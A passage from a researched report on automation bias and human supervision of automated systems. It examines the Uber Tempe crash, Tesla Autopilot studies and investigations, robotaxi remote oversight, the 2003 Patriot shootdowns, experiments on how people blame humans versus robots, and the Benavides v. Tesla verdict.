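where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 44 mph (64.5 feet per second) and the 0.92 g that police measured on that road, it is about 70 feet. A driver could have travelled the first 173 of the 243 feet at full speed before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds. By the time Vasquez looked up, even instant full braking would probably have come slightly too late to stop short of Herzberg.

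### Overtrust, or something else?

Lack of time therefore doesn't explain the crash, and poor training probably doesn't either. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalkers and the system's limits, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The display was a more serious weakness because it gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, though a driver watching the road would not have needed one.

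About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because its software was disengaging, and Vasquez took control within three seconds, so she could evidently respond to a request. She was in effect behaving as if she were in a takeover car, and she may have overtrusted the alerts, expecting the car to warn her of anything important. She may instead have known the risk and been bored. Nobody measured her trust before the crash, so only her overreliance is certain.

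The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber had set a clear standard for how closely she should have monitored the car, requiring operators to watch the road with their hands just above the wheel. The stream began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply wear out during a long watch. If good experience with the car made her complacent, that happened over the previous months.

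Uber had removed or neglected most of the safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator:

- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
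- About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. A tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, so one person now did both jobs.
- It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.
- It had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk.

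Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to ABC15. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. A plea bargain settles one person's criminal liability, so it is poor evidence of how much each safeguard would have helped.

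### A month with a supervised car

Vasquez was one operator of an experimental car. To see whether ordinary drivers behave similarly, researchers have lent people cars fitted with cameras and recorded them for weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has run several of these studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reported from the same study that drivers were more than 12 times as likely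 to take both hands off the wheel once they were accustomed to the system as when driving manually.

The researchers later reanalysed these drivers with two more groups, 29 people in all, in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). Analysts coded video of motorway driving above 25 mph. They counted a driver as distracted if she was doing something else with her eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

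| | Group A (10 people) | Group B (10 people) | Group C (9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weeks 1 and 2** | | | |
| Distracted, driving manually | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted, using Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| **Weeks 3 and 4** | | | |
| Distracted, driving manually | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracted, using Pilot Assist | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
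| Total hours with Pilot Assist | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted by the end. This fits the idea that people check a machine less as it keeps working. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* gives some support to the idea that drivers are careful at first. In that study, people new to partial automation drove five kinds of car on motorways near Salt Lake City. In their first session, they paid more attention to the road with the automation than when driving manually.

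However, the evidence for the change in groups A and B comes from very little driving. The ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes or so in the last two weeks, and were distracted for about nine of them. One or two drivers eating a meal could account for much of that. The evidence about hands is equally limited. In weeks 3 and 4, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, or about four minutes in total. In the new analysis, the odds of having both hands off were 17 times those in manual driving, with an interval from 3 to 88. Group B almost never took both hands off.

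Group C provides far more data. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. It is unclear why group C differed from the other groups. Its drivers had a newer version of the software, which steered on more stretches of road and gave more insistent warnings. The researchers had also recruited people who drove more on motorways for this group, and its training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training stressed its limits. Any of these could have increased reliance.

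The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may turn it on first. In that case the automation didn't cause the distraction, although it may have made her more willing to eat at 60 mph. An experimenter could separate these effects by randomly assigning when drivers use the system, but would lose the natural behaviour that makes a field study useful.

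In a second IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes how they responded to the car's attention reminders. Autopilot checked their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no turning force for a while, the system displayed a reminder, then escalated to louder and more visible alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

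Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when they had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning was weak evidence of inattention. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. Video suggested that drivers had become less attentive despite the fall in escalations. In the seconds around each reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before they had to nudge the wheel, but knowing when a reminder would appear did not help them notice a hazard.

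None of these studies recorded enough driving to show whether the distraction caused crashes. Glancing at a phone on an empty motorway may be less dangerous when the car is steering than when the driver is. The results show a change in attention, but estimating the added risk requires other evidence.

### US investigations in late 2026

The NTSB can only recommend changes after a crash, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can order a recall. NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation of a possible defect and may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, the last step before it seeks a recall.

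NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot dealt most directly with overreliance. It began in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles, and led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, in which Tesla changed the software's attention warnings. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, longer than Vasquez had after the bend, so lack of time is unlikely to explain most of them. The same month, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had done enough.

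The agency's newer cases mostly concern FSD and raise different questions. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Investigators are examining whether the software detects when glare or dust has degraded its cameras and then warns the driver properly. Without a warning, drivers may, through no fault of their own, overestimate what the car can detect at that moment.

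NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's Chinese-language article *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). These reports are mainly evidence about the software, because a driver who fails to stop a car from running a red light may have been inattentive, or the car may have moved off too suddenly for her to react.

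The causes of the most recent crashes are the least certain. In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a Model 3 that had crashed into a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends, the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on. If he was telling the truth, he relied on the car completely and its driver monitoring failed to stop him. But drivers have a reason to blame the software, so their accounts can't establish what happened without the car's data.

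The number of vehicles under investigation is a poor measure of how common overreliance is, because it includes every car with the relevant software, even those whose drivers watch the road carefully.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators start from crashes and work backwards. To find out how dangerous inattention is, they would also need to know how often drivers are inattentive when nothing goes wrong.

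Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers were distracted in 80% of crashes involving a supervised car. If *c* is the share of crashes with a distracted driver and *b* the share of all driving time in which drivers are distracted, the crash rate while distracted, compared with the rate while attentive, is

(*c* / *b*) / [(1 − *c*) / (1 − *b*)]

If drivers are distracted for 10% of their driving time, their crash rate while distracted is 36 times their rate while attentive. If they are distracted for a third of the time, as group C was, it is 8 times as high. The crash reports are consistent with both figures, so choosing between them requires observing how often people are distracted in ordinary driving. Even then, a higher crash rate wouldn't prove that distraction was the cause, since people might be distracted more often on roads where crashes are more likely anyway.

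Successful interventions are missing from accident reports too. If a driver brakes in time when her car fails to detect a cyclist, there is no crash to investigate. Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell whether supervisors catch half of a car's dangerous mistakes or 99% of them. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. That record contained little sign of the danger to pedestrians, and it didn't include crashes that operators had prevented.

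Company records can have the same gap. In under a year, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phones, but it checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. It kept no record of the checks that found nothing, so the share of checks that found a violation is unknown.

Comparing crash rates between cars with and without automation gives a partial answer but can also mislead. IIHS researchers found that Nissan Rogues with the ProPILOT Assist system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance systems. The reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely have much use for ProPILOT, so the researchers suspected that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible, possibly better headlights. If partial automation prevents some crashes while overreliance causes others, the overall rate would show only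 the net effect.

### Who watches a robotaxi?

Driverless taxis have no driver to become complacent, but companies still use people as a safeguard. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These monitors have the same problem staying alert as Vasquez did, and they have no steering wheel or brake pedal in front of them.

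Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has remote workers who respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. These workers can fail because they misread a scene, are too busy to answer, or approve whatever plan the car generates. Only the last is clearly automation bias.

Delays can depend on how workers are assigned to cars. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour, and requests arrive at random. A worker who looks after 20 cars is busy a third of the time, so about one request in three has to wait. If five workers share 100 cars, each is just as busy, but by the standard queueing formula only about 3% of requests have to wait.

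This calculation does not hold when many cars need help at once. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do. The company said that the backlog delayed some responses and that stopped cars added to the congestion. More careful staff could not have prevented the backlog, because there were too many requests for the people available.

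Remote staff may also miss mistakes when the car does not request help. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) reports that the evidence is three social media videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. If the cars are speeding because they fail to recognise school zones, nothing would prompt them to request help there, so someone would have to watch them or check their speed afterwards.

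There is little public evidence on how attentive these remote workers are. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many cars each worker handles, how long they take to answer and how often their answers are wrong. An operator could also send its workers occasional test scenes with known answers, including some where the car's proposed action is dangerous, and publish how many of the dangerous proposals they catch.

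### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. The 2003 version used rules that engineers had written rather than machine learning, so it wasn't an AI-powered robot. But its crews had a task similar to overseeing one, because they had to decide within seconds or minutes whether to accept a machine's classification.

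On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had received no reply to a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

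The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This was automation bias in its plainest form. But the inquiry also found causes that had nothing to do with the crew's attitude:

- The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
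- The crew's training had covered general threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on how to identify false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The crew would have needed some idea of how often such an alarm is false. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot units had faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for an anti-radiation missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. If Iraq had also fired one real anti-radiation missile and the system had recognised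 it, only one alarm in five would have been genuine. As with the inspection robot's flags, most alarms can be false when real threats are rare.

Even with those odds, holding fire was not an obvious choice for people who thought they might have a minute to live. If a missile would kill more people than an aircraft carries, a crew might reasonably fire even when the chance that the track is a missile is well below one half. The case for waiting is stronger because the track was likely to become clearer, and the inquiry's finding suggests that even a short delay could have saved the Tornado.

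Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the system showed false tracks of a ballistic missile. A command post ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend an attack. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. On this account, the people in charge believed a false track, but the fatal mistake was misjudging what their own order would do. A crew that distrusted the system's classifications could have made the same mistake if it had not realized the system was in automatic mode.

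The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It also noted that operators had been trained to trust the software. Overtrust and poor training are therefore compatible explanations in the Tornado case, because the army had taught its crews to trust the system more than its performance in those conditions deserved.

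## Who is held responsible when a person and a robot fail together?

After the Tempe crash, investigators found fault with both Uber and its safety driver, but prosecutors charged only the driver. Investigators, prosecutors and newspaper readers can mean different things when they ask who was responsible for a crash.

Suppose oil smears the camera lens on the inspection arm. The arm passes a cracked casting, the packer packs it without looking, and a driver's brakes later fail. Causal responsibility depends on what changed the outcome. The casting would have stayed in the factory if the arm had flagged it, if the packer had spotted the crack or if a technician had cleaned the lens. Moral blame is the judgment that someone did wrong without a good excuse, and a packer whose manager allows her two seconds per casting has a fairly good excuse. Legal liability is an obligation to pay or face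 punishment under the law of a particular place. It can exist without blame, since many countries make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. Felt responsibility is the packer's sense that the outcome depends on her.

Causal shares don't have to add up to 100%. Any one of three people or machines could have kept the cracked casting in the factory, so each is fully a cause of the accident. Likewise, a questionnaire respondent can give both the packer and the arm 80 out of 100 for blame. When a jury has to divide fault into percentages, they must total 100, so they aren't comparable with questionnaire ratings.

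### Blame for acting and for standing by

Malle, Scheutz and others reported in 2015 that people judge a robot in a moral dilemma differently from a person. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, followed this up in 2016 with three online experiments. Participants read about a coal mine where a train carrying four miners had lost its brakes. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI system could either switch the train to a side rail, where it would kill one miner, or do nothing, in which case the four would die. In the third experiment, the choice was whether to drop a heavy cart in the train's path. The robots appeared only in text and drawings. Participants rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved, from none to the most possible.

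| | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, with pictures** | | |
| Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| **Experiment 3, text only** | | |
| Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| **Experiment 3, with a picture** | | |
| Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the human much more for sacrificing one person to save four than for standing by, but blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for standing by. Robots got 16 to 27 points less blame than humans for acting, and only about 4 to 7 points more for standing by. The result is often summarised as people blaming robots for inaction, but people seem mainly to have excused the robot for acting.

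Up to about a third of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and many of them rated its blame at zero. Those zeros lowered the robots' average blame ratings, but the pattern remained when Malle and Scheutz left these people out.

When the drawing showed a humanoid robot, the ratings looked more like those for the human. In the first experiment, participants blamed the humanoid about 10 points more for acting than for standing by. Malle and Scheutz concluded that a robot's appearance can change moral judgments about it. However, they based this mostly on finding that ratings for the mechanical robot differed from those for the human, while ratings for the humanoid did not. When they compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

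The whole pattern is also fragile. It disappeared in the first experiment when the wording drew attention to the miner who would die. It did not appear reliably in the second experiment, the largest of the three with 941 people, where even the mechanical robot got more blame for acting. Malle and Scheutz reported this as a failure to replicate. In the third experiment, the comparison with pictures gave a *p* value of 0.08. The text-only comparison gave 0.031, apparently from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

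*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) describes a study of a dilemma in which a drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but gave artificial agents similar blame for either. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people who had caused the accident.

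### Doctors and the end of life

People can also object to a machine making a decision without blaming it for the result. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with a total of 5,837 people. Participants judged decisions by a human or an AI doctor about patients who were mostly unconscious. They approved less of withdrawing life support when the AI made the decision than when the human doctor did. The gap remained when the AI only recommended withdrawal and a person made the final decision.

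There was no gap when the doctor kept life support going or ended a patient's life by active means such as a lethal injection. The active cases included patients who had asked to die, so the request may have mattered more than the method. Laakasuo and colleagues identify the patient's autonomy as one of the factors. The gap came partly from beliefs that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. Those beliefs are reasonable grounds for disapproval if they are true of the system.

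These experiments measured approval, so they don't show whom people would blame if the decision turned out to be a mistake. Someone who disapproves of the AI's decision might blame the hospital that let it decide.

### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

The mine and hospital scenarios mostly concern one decision-maker, but in many accidents with automated cars, both the car and its driver could have prevented the harm. Awad et al. (2020) tested how people divide blame in such cases by having them read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to monitor and correct the first, and each could be a human or a machine. The version with a human monitoring a machine resembles Tesla's Autopilot.

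When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into the pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver. In the first two studies, the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine, received roughly 60 more points of blame out of 100 than the other driver.

The results differed when the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to intervene. Participants blamed the human more, even though both had made the same mistake.

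| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 (14.5 to 20.5) |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and five | 3.6 (1.9 to 5.2) |
| 4 | 375 | A mock newspaper article | 10.7 (6.5 to 15.0) |
| 5 | 2,000 | A mock newspaper article | 2.6 (0.9 to 4.3) |

The intervals come from the published standard errors. The ratings in studies 2 and 3 combine blame with causal responsibility. The first study, with 786 people, gave a gap of 16.9 points, but that figure also includes cars with two human or two machine drivers.

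Awad and Levine say the finding replicated in every study, and its direction did. But when the fifth study repeated the fourth with a nationally representative American sample, the gap fell from about 11 points to less than 3. People probably do tend to blame the human more, but among the general public the difference may be too small to matter much in any one case.

People also blamed a machine less when a human had failed along with it. In the second study, they gave the machine 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and failed to swerve, but 59.5 when a human monitor had also failed. Some reduction is reasonable, because a second driver who should have intervened is another cause of the death. The unequal ratings of the human and the machine in the same car are better evidence of bias, since both had made the same mistake.

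Awad and Levine predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers in such cases, leaving them too little reason to improve their designs. They suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead.

### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over the system. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and the organisations behind it. In two of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, much of the criticism fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

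Her argument combines three claims about an accident: the person had little control, the person got more blame than that control justified, and the organisation got less. Case histories can show that this happens, but not how often. Someone also has to judge how much control the person had, and the parties to an accident often disagree about that.

The experiments by Awad and Levine support the idea that a human can draw blame away from a machine. They don't test the claim about control, because in their scenarios either driver could have prevented the death. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing it in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They argue that drivers can't reasonably be expected to stay vigilant while a car drives itself and then take over at once when it fails. They found that people blamed drivers even for crashes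 the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies that compared an automated car with a human driver. People took into account how difficult the situation was, but they blamed the automated car more regardless. This is consistent with the results on shared control, because here the human and the machine were driving different cars. Someone can judge a driverless taxi more harshly than a human taxi driver for the same crash, and still blame the human more when both share control of one car.

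*Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023) compared human drivers whose AI assistant was on with drivers whose assistant was off. After a crash, people held the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible if the assistant had been on, and held the assistant about one standard deviation more responsible. When the drive ended safely, they held the assistant about 3.5 standard deviations more responsible if it had been on. If that pattern is general, people credit machines for successes more readily than they blame them for failures.

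The Tempe case fits Elish's description only in part, because an attentive operator could probably have stopped the car.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to decide how to divide fault between a careless driver and the company that made his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

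The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before the trial. Several of the facts point to McGee:

- He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which gave him about 11 seconds at that speed.
- He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. About a minute before the crash, the display had warned him that cruise control would not brake.
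- He knew before the crash that the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching for them was his job.

Others point to Tesla:

- The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning about them.
- Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one.
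- In three months, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of it.

The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking, and about what McGee expected from the car. He testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. If so, he overtrusted its ability to do that, though he knew it would not stop for signs. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have looked at his phone even without Autopilot.

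Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She threw out two of the claims but let the jury decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. She reasoned that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

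In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owes a third of that total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company's conduct rather than compensate the victims. More than four-fifths of the award against Tesla therefore does not depend on how the jury divided the fault. McGee was not a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

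The verdict is not final. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also claimed that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would be a little under $130 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A manufacturers' association supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026,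 Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he had plenty of time and control. Still, the case counts against a simple version of Elish's idea, because the jury held the carmaker partly responsible even though there was an obvious human culprit who accepted much of the blame. The verdict also fits only half of Awad and Levine's prediction, since the jury blamed the driver more but did not absolve the carmaker.

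One verdict is weak evidence of how juries decide in general, and cases that settle never reach a jury. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame, as Marquette University Law School notes. The people hurt in the Benavides case had not chosen to use Autopilot, which may have made that jury more willing to hold the company responsible.

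### Does shared responsibility change what people do?

A supervisor who expects to share the blame has less to gain from checking. In the earlier factory example, a check takes ten cents' worth of the packer's time and prevents 40 cents' worth of expected harm. If she expects to bear less than a quarter of that harm, through blame, lost pay or guilt, the check isn't worth her while. If she expects to bear all of it and gets no credit for speed, she may recheck castings even when the check isn't worth the time.

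Blame could also discourage people from correcting a machine. Awad and Levine suggest that drivers might learn to leave a car's mistaken override uncorrected so that the car is blamed. They mention a suspicion that some American judges rely too heavily on risk assessment tables because this reduces their responsibility if a released person commits a crime. This is speculation that they did not test.

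Experiments have tested whether people feel less in control when a robot is involved. In a 2020 study by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues, people had to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They lost points for stopping it and lost more if it burst. Sometimes they worked alongside Cozmo, a small programmed robot that could also stop the balloon. After stopping the balloon themselves, people reported less control over the outcome when the robot was there than when they worked alone. An air pump in the robot's place did not have this effect. Ciardo and colleagues interpret the result as a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences.

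That result comes from ratings in a game. Participants weren't asked to watch for a robot's failures, so the study can't show that a lower sense of agency makes people miss them. A sense of agency also differs from felt responsibility. For example, a packer can feel that she has little control over a robot arm and still feel responsible for every casting in the box.

In a 2017 experiment by Frederike Beyer and colleagues, participants did a similar task with what they believed was a human partner. Participants again reported feeling less control, and their brains responded less strongly to the outcomes. This hints that people who share a task may pay less attention to how it turns out, which would matter for someone supervising a robot. But the partner in this experiment was not a robot, and a weaker brain response doesn't show that a person would miss a failure.

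In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people missed more defects when a robot had inspected the boards first, but they felt about as responsible as people working alone. A questionnaire may be too crude to detect a small drop in how responsible people feel.

The best evidence that responsibility affects checking comes from flight simulations with software aids. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They missed fewer events that the software had failed to flag and followed its wrong advice less often. The study measured these errors directly rather than through a questionnaire. But the experimenters varied whether students had to account for their work, not how responsible they felt, and the students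 knew somebody would ask about it soon afterwards. Accountability might have less effect on a packer who has heard nothing about her checks for a year.

In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable did not reliably change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This finding links felt responsibility to missed failures more directly than any of the robot experiments do, but it comes from an after-the-fact analysis, and pilots who feel accountable may also be more careful in general.

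In another experiment that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events the software had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. A manager who assigns two people to watch a robot therefore can't assume that they will catch more of its failures than one would, especially if each expects the other to be looking.

Accountability can help only people who are able to check the robot. It gives a supervisor a reason to check, but it doesn't give her more time or a better display. If she can't detect the robot's failure in time, holding her accountable for it doesn't prevent accidents and puts her in the position Elish describes.

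## Which designs, training and rules keep reliance in line with a robot's ability?

A supervisor who is accountable for a robot's mistakes still needs some way to notice them. Designers, trainers and lawmakers have tried several measures to help. A good measure makes people rely less on the robot when it is wrong, but not when it is right. In the example of the 100 recommendations, the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows (*F*) should fall while the share of right ones (*H*) stays the same.

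Many measures make people more or less willing to follow a robot without making them better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones. A sticker saying that robots make mistakes might lead people to follow both less often, and a friendly voice might lead them to follow both more often. Such measures can still be worth using if following a bad decision is much more harmful than rejecting a good one, or the reverse.

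### What the robot communicates

A confidence display helps if the robot is wrong more often when it reports low confidence. In an invented example, an inspection robot makes recommendations on 100 castings, gets 80 right and marks 25 of the 100 as uncertain. A packer follows the other 75 recommendations and judges the 25 uncertain castings herself, getting 70% right.

| | Right when confident | Right when uncertain | Packer's correct decisions (of 100) |
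|---|---|---|---|
| Informative display | 90% | 50% | 85 |
| Uninformative display | 80% | 80% | 77.5 |
| No display, packer always follows | – | – | 80 |

With the uninformative display, she does worse than if she had followed every recommendation. Even the informative display helps only if she exceeds the robot's 50% accuracy on the castings that are hard for it to classify. She probably will if the problem is oil on the lens, but perhaps not if the crack is too fine for her or the robot to see.

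Experiments on such displays have had mixed results. Wischnewski and colleagues describe studies in which confidence levels, uncertainty information or updates on reliability improved calibration. In another study, showing the probability of each possible answer did not help, and in another, unreliable cues led to overtrust. Some displays also added to people's workload. In Okamura and Yamada's study, people who were prompted only when they seemed to be relying too much or too little did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. Rechkemmer and colleagues found that people given a false reliability figure soon disregarded it and relied on what they observed. But a packer whose robot fails once in a thousand castings sees too few failures to correct a false figure that way.

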